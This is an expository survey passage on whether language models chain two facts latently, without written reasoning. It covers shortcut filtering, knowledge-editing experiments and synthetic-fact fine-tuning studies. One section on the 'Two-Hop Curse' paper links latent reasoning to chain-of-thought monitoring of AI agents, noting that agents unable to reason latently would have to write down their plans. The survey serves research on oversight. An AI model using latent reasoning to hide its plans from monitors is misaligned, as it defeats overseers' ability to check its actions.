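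Either explanation also has to account for the improvement in later models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model, correctly answered 60 per cent of a set of two-hop questions. The set includes bridges such as the age at which Tesla died, so a number can serve as a bridge.

### Routes that the filters may leave open

A question can pass all three filters and still contain a hint. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested a version of OLMo 2 on prompts that contained only the head entity and the second relation. For the Johansson question, this would mean giving her name and asking about the Olympics without mentioning her birth. When the model answered the full two-hop question correctly, it also tended to assign the right answer a higher probability on the shortened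 prompt.

This could be a shortcut from the head to the answer, or the model's representation of a person may already include prominent attributes such as nationality. A model asked for "the capital of Hans Christian Andersen" might well give Copenhagen by way of Denmark, skipping the first relation but still using the bridge. If nationality is more prominent than birth year in these representations, that would be another reason why countries are easier bridges.

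*Layer-Order Inversion* adds that direct recall seems to have more influence in weaker models and on harder questions. The few correct answers to year questions may therefore be especially likely to include shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* distinguishes factual shortcuts, which link a particular head to a particular answer, from structural ones, such as treating arithmetic operations as if their order never mattered. Searching for pairs of names cannot find structural shortcuts.

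Besides filtering the questions, one could check the model's internal representations. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SOCRATES, found that the head entity's representation carries information about the bridge when a model reasons latently. When the model uses a factual shortcut, the representation looks more like the one for a single-fact question. They used this difference to build a measure that sorts questions into the two groups with about 90 per cent accuracy. However, they had sorted their test questions by their own criteria, so any mistake in those criteria carries over to the measure. A 10 per cent error rate is also a problem when shortcuts are rare. If one answer in ten came from a shortcut and the measure were 90 per cent accurate on both groups, half of the answers it flagged as shortcuts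 would be false alarms.

### Shortcuts in models trained to reason with vectors

Some researchers train models to take several latent steps before answering. In each step, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input, instead of writing a word and reading it back. This gives the model several passes through its layers, so the task is easier than recalling two facts in one pass. The intermediate steps are also easy to remove, and Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) used this in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* to test whether the answers depend on them.

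Cui and colleagues trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with four such methods, on grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and on logic puzzles with invented words. In one puzzle, Eva is a sterpus, every sterpus is a zumpus, and further rules lead through jompus and terpus to gerpus. The model has to say whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. When they reduced the number of latent steps to zero, three of the four methods did almost as well on the puzzles as before. On the word problems, Llama trained with the CODI method still got about 30 per cent right.

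A second test kept the steps but added random noise before the model answered. For Llama, the noise was about a hundred times as large as a typical latent vector. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent, without and with noise.

| Method | Word problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37 / 21 | 99 / 99 |
| CODI | 56 / 27 | 100 / 100 |
| SIM-CoT | 56 / 10 | 100 / 98 |
| CoLaR | 25 / 3 | 98 / 61 |
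| Written chain of thought | 62 / 0 | 91 / 0 |

Coconut and CODI train the latent steps mainly through their effect on later text and the final answer, while SIM-CoT and CoLaR also train each step to match written reasoning. Cui and colleagues conclude that closer supervision reduces shortcuts. The results on word problems support this, but on the puzzles the noise lowered SIM-CoT's score by only two points. Only CoLaR clearly depended on its latent steps in both tasks, and it was also by far the least accurate method on word problems.

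The comparison with written reasoning is weaker evidence than it appears. Each puzzle offers two options, so if the noise had disrupted only the model's reasoning, the model could still have guessed correctly about half the time. A score near zero suggests that the noise also stopped the model from giving a valid answer.

A correct answer without latent steps also doesn't prove that the model skipped the reasoning. It may have followed Eva's chain within its layers in a single pass, as a two-hop question requires. In one puzzle, the tokens that Coconut attended to most while answering all came from the question, not the latent steps. That would happen if the model was using surface cues or if it was reasoning directly from the rules.

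Cui and colleagues then asked whether a latent step can hold several possibilities at once. They had GPT-2, trained with an improved version of Coconut, take some latent steps on a word problem and then finish it in writing 100 times. After one latent step, the 100 attempts produced 28 different final answers on average, compared with nine after one written step. After five steps, the averages were 16 for latent steps and 1.4 for written ones. The right answer was among the 100 more often with latent steps (69 against 44 per cent after five steps), but the most common answer was right slightly less often (39 against 44 per cent). If ordinary models similarly spread a bridge over 1983, 1984 and 1985, that bridge would be of little use for finding an Olympic host.

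### How complete a filter can be

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that filtering documents on the scale of a pretraining corpus is too difficult to support firm conclusions about memorisation, so they use invented facts, which no model can have seen in pretraining. Even a larger search for names would miss some shortcuts, because a page may refer to an entity by a nickname or in another language, and a model may link a head to an answer through a third entity that occurs with both. Stricter filters leave questions about increasingly obscure or oddly matched entities, and failures on those may be weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary ones.

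A filter for natural facts can't be complete, but it may not need to be. The year questions serve as a rough control, because they went through the same filters and the best models answered only about 6 per cent of them. If leaks were equally common among the country questions, they could account for only a small part of a score above 80 per cent. Leaks could be more common there, since facts about countries appear on many pages. Even so, leaks alone could explain the country result only if the filters failed on most of the 166 country questions and on very few of the nearly 7,000 year questions.

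## Editing one fact and asking the two-hop question

Researchers can try to filter out questions whose answers a model may have memorised. They can also keep these questions, change one of the facts the model has stored, and see whether its answer to the two-hop question changes too.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the British prime minister as an example. A model trained on text from 2021 has stored that Boris Johnson is prime minister and that he is married to Carrie Johnson. A researcher edits the model's weights so that it names Rishi Sunak as prime minister, confirms the edit by asking who the prime minister is, and then asks, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" If the model retrieves the edited fact and then retrieves Sunak's wife, the answer should change to Akshata Murty, provided that the model had already stored whom Sunak married. If the model has a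 direct link from the office to Carrie Johnson, the answer should stay the same, because the edit doesn't change that link.

The researcher could instead edit the second fact and give Boris Johnson a different wife. This is a weaker test of chaining, because the correct combined answer is then the name that the edit put into the model. Some edits make a model produce the new name where it doesn't belong, so the model could pass without chaining the two facts. Editing who is prime minister avoids this problem because that edit doesn't mention Murty, the correct combined answer.

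### Editing methods and MQuAKE

Many of the experiments use ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from 2022. It treats part of a feed-forward block as a memory, in which a matrix *M* turns a key vector for the subject into a value vector that carries facts about it. Let *k* be the key that arises when the model reads "United Kingdom", and *v* a value that makes it answer "Rishi Sunak". ROME replaces *M* with

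*M*′ = *M* + (*v* − *Mk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

Multiplying *M*′ by *k* gives *v*, so the model now retrieves Sunak. The matrix *C* describes the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits the effect on other subjects. ROME changes a single layer, and the edit works only if a vector close to *k* reaches that layer. Two related methods are MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into more local ones.

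Zhong and colleagues took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept those in which GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could recall every fact. They replaced one or more facts in each chain with false ones and had ChatGPT write three versions of each combined question. A model got credit if it answered any of the three correctly. The table gives GPT-J's results on 3,000 chains, in per cent.

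| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Combined question | Combined question, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J had a compositionality gap of about 60 per cent before anyone edited it, so a ROME edit accounts for the fall from 40.5 to 7.4 per cent, not the whole fall from 88.3. That is still a large loss, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods hard-code facts instead of integrating them. *DeepEdit* (2024) later found that 998 of the 3,000 answers became wrong when researchers applied the edits for all the chains at once, because the edits conflicted. The figures above come from editing one chain at a time, so this problem doesn't affect them.

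A second set of 1,868 questions uses real changes of office-holder between April 2021 and April 2023, like the one from Johnson to Sunak. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled every new office-holder, but its accuracy on the combined questions fell from 34.3 to 0.3 per cent. After MEND edits, it recalled 99 per cent of the new office-holders and answered 16 per cent of the combined questions correctly. If the model stored the combined answers separately, there is no obvious reason why MEND would change them and ROME would not, so at least some of ROME's failures probably have another cause.

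Chain of thought helped after ROME edits, but this doesn't show why the edited models failed without it. Writing out "Rishi Sunak" should help whether the model relied on a direct link or the edit was in the wrong layer.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Two of their six tests concern composition. For example, an edit might give the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. One test uses the edited fact as the first hop, with a question about the profession of Prince's sibling. The other uses it as the second hop, with a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.

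Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model could already supply the other facts needed. Even so, GPT-2 XL answered 38 per cent of the questions correctly after ROME edits, whether the edit changed the first hop or the second. After MEND edits, it answered 17 per cent correctly when the first hop had changed and 14 per cent when the second had. These scores are mostly higher than those on MQuAKE, but MQuAKE includes longer chains and counts failed edits.

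They also left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". With the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and recent facts, accuracy on first-hop changes was 75 per cent, against 48 per cent with ROME. A model can therefore often combine a new fact with one it has stored, even when it fails to do so after a weight edit. But because the new fact is in the prompt, this success doesn't show that the model reuses a stored copy of it.

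The wrong answers are more informative. For each of three models, Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures that followed ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of them. In 31 to 45 per cent it avoided answering, for example by writing "unknown", and in the rest it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text. The samples cover all six tests, so the proportions for composition alone may differ. Still, if separately stored answers were the main reason for failure, we would expect the old answer to be much more common.

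### Old answers and direct links

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, focused on cases where a model still gave the old answer after an edit. They edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 on the MQuAKE chains and asked each combined question in three wordings. In 15 to 24 per cent of chains, depending on the model and the editor, the model answered all the single questions correctly but gave the old answer to at least one wording of the combined question. Ju and colleagues infer that a shortcut produced the old answer. Other wrong answers were again more common, at 39 to 58 per cent of chains.

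To support this inference, they counted how often the head and the old answer occur together in Wikipedia. "Twitter" and "United States of America", from a question about the nationality of Twitter's chief executive, occur together about 35,000 times. On average, the counts were higher for chains in which the old answer survived in all three wordings. A direct link would produce this difference, but an edit in the wrong layer wouldn't obviously do so. However, a few very common pairs can dominate an average, and the most common pairs have answers like "English" and "United States of America", which a confused model might give anyway. A fairer comparison would keep the answer the same and vary only how often the head occurs with it.

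Ju and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcuts. For each combined question, they set to zero the neurons that contributed most to the original answer, using only chains whose head and answer occur together more than ten times. For LLaMA-2 with ROME, the share of chains in which the model still gave the old answer fell from 32.1 to 25.4 per cent, but the share with a correct new answer rose only from 17.7 to 19.2 per cent. If the shortcut had been the only obstacle to chaining, correct answers should have risen by about as much as old answers fell. The neurons may also not have belonged to a shortcut, because they were chosen for their effect on the combined answer, and neurons that perform the last lookup in a chain would have such an effect too.

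### The same edit at different depths

Even without a shortcut, a model can still give the old answer if it answers the two-hop question from a second copy of the fact that the edit missed. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this by making the same ROME edits at different layers of the 28-layer GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to a rephrased question about the edited fact ("single") and to the two-hop question.

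| Edited layer | First fact edited: single | First fact edited: two-hop | Second fact edited: single | Second fact edited: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Edits to the first fact worked best in early layers, and edits to the second worked best in late ones. Late edits often failed even on the single question, so the table understates this contrast. For the second fact, the two-hop score was 5 per cent of the single-question score at layer 5 and 36 per cent at layer 20. A researcher who edited only layer 5 would see the single answer change and the combined answer stay wrong, and might conclude that the model never looks up the second fact.

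*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reported that models retrieve facts about the bridge entity from deeper feed-forward layers than they use for single-hop questions. *CaKE* (2025) explains why ROME fails in such cases. If the model represents the bridge entity only above the edited layer, the key that triggers the edit never reaches that layer.

Much of the gain on second facts from copies at six depths, shown in the bottom row of the table, may be spurious. With six copies, the model also gave the new answer to questions about other subjects. On a separate test of whether similar facts stayed intact, its score fell from 76 per cent with one copy at layer 5 to 17 per cent with six. When the second fact has changed, the new name is also the correct combined answer, so a model that overuses it will score well. When the first fact had changed, six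 copies did slightly worse than a single edit at layer 5. He and colleagues also found that the old answer often remained among the model's ten most probable tokens after an edit. They suggest that ROME overpowers the old fact without erasing it.

Newer editors and models show the same dependence on the edited fact's position. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, a 2025 method that also writes into early feed-forward layers, on versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3 with seven or eight billion parameters. The models answered 30 to 58 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when only the first fact had changed, but 6 to 12 per cent when only the second had. Editors designed around the model's circuits do better. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that one of them reduced the difference between single-hop and multi-hop accuracy on GPT-2 XL from 49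 points with ROME to about 25.

### Replacing the bridge entity

A researcher can distinguish a shortcut from an edit that didn't reach the right place by putting the new bridge entity directly into the network. If the model then gives the new combined answer, its upper layers can use the bridge entity, and the edit had failed to supply it. If the model still gives the old answer, a shortcut linking the question directly to that answer is a better explanation, as long as the model knows the second fact and the same replacement works on other questions.

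Shi ran this control on 213 MQuAKE questions in which the edit changed the first fact but not the second. After fine-tuning on the new fact, Qwen2.5 answered 30 per cent of them correctly. After editing with CaKE, which adds practice questions for each new fact, it answered 27 per cent correctly. Before any edit, it had answered 54 per cent of the same questions correctly with its original facts.

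In one of Shi's examples, an edit makes a person called Lena Hart a citizen of Japan, and the question asks for the head of state of her country. Shi took the vector that the unedited model forms at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Shi then put it into a middle layer of the edited model, replacing the vector at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the 213 questions, this raised accuracy to about 55 per cent, from between 21 and 28 per cent depending on the editing method. Inserting a vector for the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20 per cent, so the improvement did not come from merely disturbing the original vector. This suggests that in many of the failures, the second lookup still worked but the edit hadn't given it the right input.

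The same replacement in the unedited Qwen2.5 produced the new combined answer 68 per cent of the time. Since Lena Hart's name was still in the prompt, a direct link from her name to the old answer would have preserved that answer if it were strong enough to override the replacement. Such links can therefore explain the answers to at most about a third of these questions, and probably fewer, because the models lacked 9 to 14 per cent of the second facts.

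The control shows that a model can chain through the bridge, but not that it did so before the researcher intervened, because a clear vector for Japan might override a direct link that normally determines the answer. In Shi's measurements of the edited models, the layer-24 vector at the bridge phrase was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 per cent after it. The model had learned to output "Japan" without much change in the vector that its second lookup uses. Between 25 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers after fine-tuning or CaKE were the bridge entity itself, such as "Japan" where the correct answer was a head of state.

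When Shi added a training term that pulled this vector towards the model's representation of Japan, accuracy on the 213 questions rose to 71 per cent, although the training data contained no two-hop examples. Shi's scoring accepts a correct answer anywhere in the output. Under a stricter rule that rejects outputs containing the bridge or the old answer, accuracy is 50 per cent, still above the 35 per cent that the unedited model reached with its original facts.

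Replacing the bridge doesn't help when the second fact has changed, because the model then needs the new fact to be in whichever layer it reads after finding the bridge. The control for this case is to repeat the edit at several depths, as He and colleagues did, and to check that the new name doesn't also appear in answers about other subjects. Both controls would be useful on the chains that Ju and colleagues found to have frequent head–answer pairs. If the model still gave the old answer on those chains under both controls, that would be much better evidence of a shortcut than if it gave the old answer after a single edit in an early layer.

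## Teaching a model two separate synthetic facts

An edited model may give an old answer because it used a shortcut or because the edit missed a copy of the fact, and researchers have to work out which. Facts about invented people avoid this problem because the model has no old answers about them. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned language models on such facts and then asked questions that combined two of the facts.

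In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks for the city where Russ's spouse was born. A model can't have learned the answer in pretraining, because nobody had written about this Russ before. In the main experiment, no fine-tuning document mentions both Russ and Showing, so only Hay connects them. If a model names the right cities more often than chance without writing anything before its answers, it must have combined the facts internally.

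A failure is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model can't chain facts latently, or only that it can't do so with facts taught this way.

### Training data, controls and results

Balesni and colleagues wrote each fact in 30 ways so that a model would learn the fact and not just one sentence. For some of the invented people, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, some given directly and others after written reasoning. The two-hop test used the remaining people, for whom the models had seen only the separate facts, so the models had practised this type of question but had not seen the answers being tested.

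The researchers trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each test question came after twenty worked examples. When the models had to answer directly, the researchers told them to write only the answer, and the open models could output only valid answers. A response that gave the right city but also named the spouse did not count, because the model might have used the written name as an intermediate step.

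A weak ability may not show up in accuracy, so Balesni and colleagues also measured loss, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. They compared this with the loss when the same answers were randomly shuffled among the questions. If a model raises the probability of the right city from 2 to 4 per cent but still assigns another city a higher probability, its accuracy stays the same, but its loss on that question falls by log 2, or about 0.69.

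The models recalled the separate facts perfectly and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they answered directly, their accuracy was at chance, and their loss was no lower on the right answers than on shuffled ones. Balesni and colleagues tested the separate facts with questions from the training data, but the models probably had not just memorised those questions, because they could also use the facts to answer new ones when they wrote out their reasoning.

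Llama's direct answers to two-hop questions stayed at chance whether its training data included two-hop examples both with and without written reasoning, only those without it, or none. Removing the examples with written reasoning made the model much worse at reasoning in writing, although it still recalled the separate facts.

The direct examples may have failed to teach composition because the model could easily memorise them. Each bridge entity appeared in two separate facts and at most one two-hop question, so a model that memorised everything would store at most three items per bridge entity instead of two. Wang and colleagues' artificial world had twenty chains for every fact, so memorising it would have meant storing far more. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may have put too little pressure on the models to learn composition, but add that ordinary pretraining text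 may not provide that pressure either.

### Two attempted remedies

The model may fail because it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, but random placement can't fully explain scores at chance. If each fact were stored in one random layer, the two would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Extra copies of the facts would raise accuracy further.

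But fine-tuning might consistently store facts in the wrong order across layers for chaining. To test this, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama the first facts (who is married to whom) while changing only layers 0 to 12, and the second facts (who was born where) while changing only layers 12 to 24. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples. They ran the three stages twice so that the model would not forget the earlier material. As a control, they ran the same stages with all layers trainable. Even with this layer assignment, the model still failed to answer two-hop questions directly.

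The other remedy was to train the model to form the bridge entity. For "Who is the spouse of the singer of the song 'Imagine'?", the model should represent John Lennon by the time it reaches the end of the song's title. Balesni and colleagues took the vector *h* at the corresponding position after the tenth of Llama's 32 layers and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

*L* = *L*_text + *c* × *L*_bridge.

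One version of *L*_bridge was low when the logit lens decoded the bridge entity's name from *h*. The other was low when *h* pointed in nearly the same direction as that name's token embedding. Neither version raised accuracy on new two-hop questions.

This second result shows little about whether the model could have used the bridge once it had formed it. The penalty fell to zero during training, but on the test questions it stayed high or soon rose again. The model had learned to produce the right vectors for its training questions, but not to find the bridge for other people. Even if it had, the penalty did not reward it for using the bridge in a second lookup. Balesni and colleagues suggest rewarding the model when the bridge vector affects its final answer, but this would require second derivatives, which are difficult to compute for models of this size.

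### Both facts in one document or prompt

The models could answer directly when the prompt stated both facts, which requires no recall. They also succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same document during fine-tuning, although they then had to draw on their weights because the document was not in the prompt.

However, a document that gives Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace also puts "Russ" near "Showing". The model could learn a direct link between the two names, a shortcut that the invented facts were meant to exclude. Balesni and colleagues put other material between the two facts to make the document more like ordinary text. Sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy to about 5 per cent, which was still above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was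 still lower than for shuffled answers.

In an online forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that a direct link could also explain these results. A model that loosely associated Russ with every city in his document would sometimes name the right one, and its loss would be better than chance. One of the paper's authors accepted the point and said that success in the same-document setting probably shouldn't count as true reasoning.

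The commenter repeated the experiment with three other couples, and in one run the model answered correctly about 25 per cent of the time. This made the commenter much more confident that the model was chaining facts. But a document about four couples mentions four cities, so a model that remembered all four and picked one at random would also be right 25 per cent of the time. The commenter noted that this baseline may be too high, since it assumes perfect memory of the document, and proposed counting how often the model gives a wrong city from the same document. If the model were only associating names, each of the three wrong cities should come up about as often as the right one.

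The difference between 5 and 25 per cent may also reflect chance variation in training. The published figure is an average over three runs, and the author confirmed that results varied a lot between runs. The author suspected that training can strengthen either a circuit for memorising answers or one for chaining facts, and that the outcome differs from run to run.

### One new fact and one familiar fact

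The models did better when only one of the facts was new. As an invented example, suppose a model learned in pretraining that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, and then learns from fine-tuning that the tower is Russ's favourite building. If it can give the year Russ's favourite building was completed without writing "Eiffel Tower", it must have combined the two facts, because no text could have linked this Russ with 1889.

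Balesni and colleagues found that models could do this, although accuracy averaged only about 20 per cent and varied widely with the types of bridge entity and answer. The result is stronger evidence of composition than most successes on real facts, because it needs no filter to remove memorised answers. It shows that at least one model could chain facts when it had only just learned one of them.

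Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, provide evidence that the chaining happens when the model answers rather than during training. If it happened during training, the model would have attached the Eiffel Tower's most prominent attributes, including its date, to Russ while learning to connect him with the tower. Feng et al. taught OLMo-7B facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", tested it on the language that people speak in his city, and compared the model's components before and after training. The new fact mattered mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers, at John Doe's name. Components in the late layers, at the end of the prompt, turned the result into "Japanese". The model seems to do two lookups in sequence when it is asked the question.

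Feng and colleagues also tested questions in which the new fact comes second. They taught the model that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple. The model had to use a fact it already knew to get from the temple to Tokyo, and then use the new one. It improved on these questions as well. They measured how high the right answer ranked among a set of options, which is more lenient than accuracy because a model could improve without ranking that answer first.

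These results also limit what we can infer from the failure with two invented facts. Newly taught facts sometimes become available to whatever chaining operation a model has, but not automatically. The training settings may matter too, since Feng and colleagues often saw generalisation only at certain learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of invented facts in a single pass at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but in the experiment with one familiar fact they used twenty passes at a rate about thirteen times lower. These differences could explain part of the contrast in results, and a cleaner comparison would use the same settings for both experiments.

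### From a curse to a caution

Balesni and colleagues first released the paper in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, with a subtitle stating that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. Karmim and colleagues still cited it under that title in 2026. The name recalls the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A.

The first version used the term for a complete failure to compose facts learned separately. It also reported that leading models, when answering directly, failed completely on more than half of the categories in a set of real two-hop questions. Based on these results, it suggested that latent reasoning might be fundamentally limited in current models. Such a limit would have helped people who monitor AI agents by reading their chain of thought, because an agent that couldn't reason latently would have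 to write down its plans.

The later version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, concludes that models are "undeniably capable" of such reasoning. Models still fail when both facts are invented, but they succeed when one is familiar, so the failure is no longer evidence of a general limit. Balesni and colleagues now warn that researchers who test only real facts may mistake memorised answers for reasoning, while those who test only invented facts may mistake an artefact of the experiment for a limit of the model. They also recommend that researchers test monitoring directly, on agents doing realistic tasks, to find out whether it works.

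One commenter thought this recommendation went too far, because simple experiments can still reveal ways models learn differently from people. An author replied that the team might have "over-updated a bit" after expecting something like the reversal curse and finding a more complicated pattern.

### Why two new facts might not combine

Balesni and colleagues' original explanation was that the model represents the bridge entity in two incompatible ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it output the word "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to the vector that forms when it reads the word "Hay". A two-hop question requires the model to use the first vector in place of the second. Writing the name down removes this mismatch because the model then reads the word "Hay".

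Later work on editing supports part of this account. Shi compared several training methods that did not directly train the bridge vector to resemble the model's usual representation of the new entity. Models trained with these methods answered 36 to 45 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in most of the relevant layers, and 14 to 24 per cent otherwise. Shi's own training term succeeded while Balesni and colleagues' penalty failed, possibly because Shi's bridges were familiar entities, for which the model already had a representation that later lookups could use.

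The mismatch alone doesn't explain why familiar bridges work better. A forum commenter suggested that if Hay appears in only two facts, the model gains nothing from forming a general concept of Hay, because concepts are mainly useful for connecting many inferences. Pretraining has already given the model such a concept of Tokyo. An author gave a similar answer but admitted that the team had no good explanation. The bridge might need to occur in many facts, or in other two-hop questions, before the model represents it in a way that supports both hops.

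The commenter later tested the idea with a matching game in which each set grouped arbitrary items, such as a country, a colour, a number and an animal. The model learned some of the connections between items in a set and then had to make the rest. A set of six items has 30 connections, counting each direction separately, and a model from the open Pythia family learned to complete the sets from 12 of them. The items of each set also formed clusters in the model's residual stream. These informal results suggest that a model can combine new associations when enough of them involve the same items. But the items were mostly familiar words, and Gemma 3 1B failed at the task when the commenter trained only a small add-on to its weights.

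Another possible explanation is that a model needs two copies of a fact. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found signs that small transformers trained from scratch learn each fact twice, once for each hop. On this view, a model can use a familiar fact as the second hop because pretraining text has already used it that way, but it has not seen Hay's birthplace used like this. One of the three pointed out in the forum discussion that this doesn't fully explain the results. In their own experiments, the first fact also had to appear as a first hop in some two-hop question, yet Balesni and colleagues' models could use a new first fact that they had seen only by itself.

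Feng and colleagues' results also cast doubt on this explanation. Their model could also use a new fact as the second hop without practice. They found that fine-tuning stores new facts in both early layers, which helps when the new fact is the first hop, and late layers, which helps when it is the second. If Llama stores invented facts in the same way, it should have an early copy of Russ's marriage and a late copy of Hay's birthplace, as the two-hop question requires. The failed attempt to force the facts into suitable layers also suggests that storage is not the only obstacle.

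Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns the mechanism for connecting facts during pretraining, when it sees a consequence of facts it already knows. They tested this by training models on facts and their consequences in different orders. Models that saw all the consequences before the facts did not learn to draw similar consequences from new facts. The forum commenter tried teaching the invented facts before the two-hop examples, but this did not help. The paper's team had also tried this without success, as far as one author could remember. So a suitable order seems to be necessary in some settings, but not enough by itself.

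The comparison between invented and familiar facts also changes the bridge, which is invented when both facts are invented and familiar when one of them is familiar. Researchers could separate the two effects by teaching a model two new facts about a familiar entity, for example that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that the mayor of Tokyo is Jane Roe, and then asking for the mayor of John Doe's city. Success would suggest that the unfamiliar bridge was the main obstacle, while failure would suggest that the model has trouble chaining two newly taught facts even when it has a good representation of the bridge.

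### Fine-tuning and pretraining

All these experiments add facts to a pretrained model, and facts added this way may differ from those learned in pretraining. A real person or city appears in many kinds of text, next to many other facts, while Hay appears only in rewordings of the same two facts. Balesni and colleagues respond that fine-tuning and pretraining seem to store facts similarly, since the reversal curse occurs after both. But this one shared failure doesn't show that the facts are equally useful for other inferences.

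*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) shows that a model's recall of a fact is a poor guide to whether it can use the fact in further inferences, even when it learned the fact in pretraining. The paper distinguishes active facts, which support such inferences, from inert ones, which a model can recall but not use in this way. In one example, a model learns to pair Paris with "crab" and is tested on whether it extends the pairing to Munich, presumably because of something it already knows about both cities. The best predictor of generalisation was whether a linear formula could read the relevant fact from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. This predicted generalisation better than recall did, even after the researchers controlled for how often the subject occurred in text. These inferences are looser than two-hop questions, but the distinction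 fits Balesni and colleagues' results, in which perfect recall of the invented facts did not make them usable in a second lookup.

Pretraining doesn't automatically make facts usable for composition either, as the failures of Karmim and colleagues' models showed. Composition may therefore depend on how varied the training text about a fact and its bridge is, rather than on the stage of training at which the model learned them. If so, fine-tuning on a much larger and more varied set of invented documents should allow a model to combine two facts it learned that way. The commenter who reran the same-document experiment expected this, and the author thought the circuits for chaining might not form below some threshold of variety.

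## Small transformers trained from scratch on two-hop facts

A fine-tuned model still has what it learned in pretraining when it answers questions about invented people, and outsiders can rarely find out what that was. Some researchers therefore train a transformer from scratch only on facts about an artificial world, so that they know every fact and combination of facts in its training data and how often each occurred.

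### A miniature fact graph

Suppose the world contains six facts, all of which involve Ben:

- Ana's friend is Ben.
- Gus's brother is Ben.
- Eva's boss is Ben.
- Ben's cousin is Finn.
- Ben's teacher is Cleo.
- Ben's neighbour is Dan.

The training data states each fact on its own. It also includes two examples that combine facts without mentioning Ben: the cousin of Ana's friend is Finn, and the teacher of Gus's brother is Cleo. We call the four facts used in these examples exposed. The facts about Eva's boss and Ben's neighbour appear only on their own, so we call them unexposed. The test uses four types of new combinations.

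| First fact | Second fact | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Who is the teacher of Ana's friend? | Cleo |
| Unexposed | Exposed | Who is the teacher of Eva's boss? | Cleo |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Who is the neighbour of Ana's friend? | Dan |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Who is the neighbour of Eva's boss? | Dan |

A model that knows the six facts and has a fully general procedure for chaining them should answer all four questions.

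Wang and colleagues' artificial world, later adopted by other studies, follows this design on a larger scale. It has 40,000 facts, of which 95 per cent are exposed. Every entity and relation is a meaningless symbol, so a model can't guess anything from a name. In a typical version, the combined training examples cover about 274,000 of the roughly 722,000 possible chains of two exposed facts. On average, each exposed fact therefore occurs about seven times as a first hop and seven times as a second hop.

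### Generalisation long after memorisation

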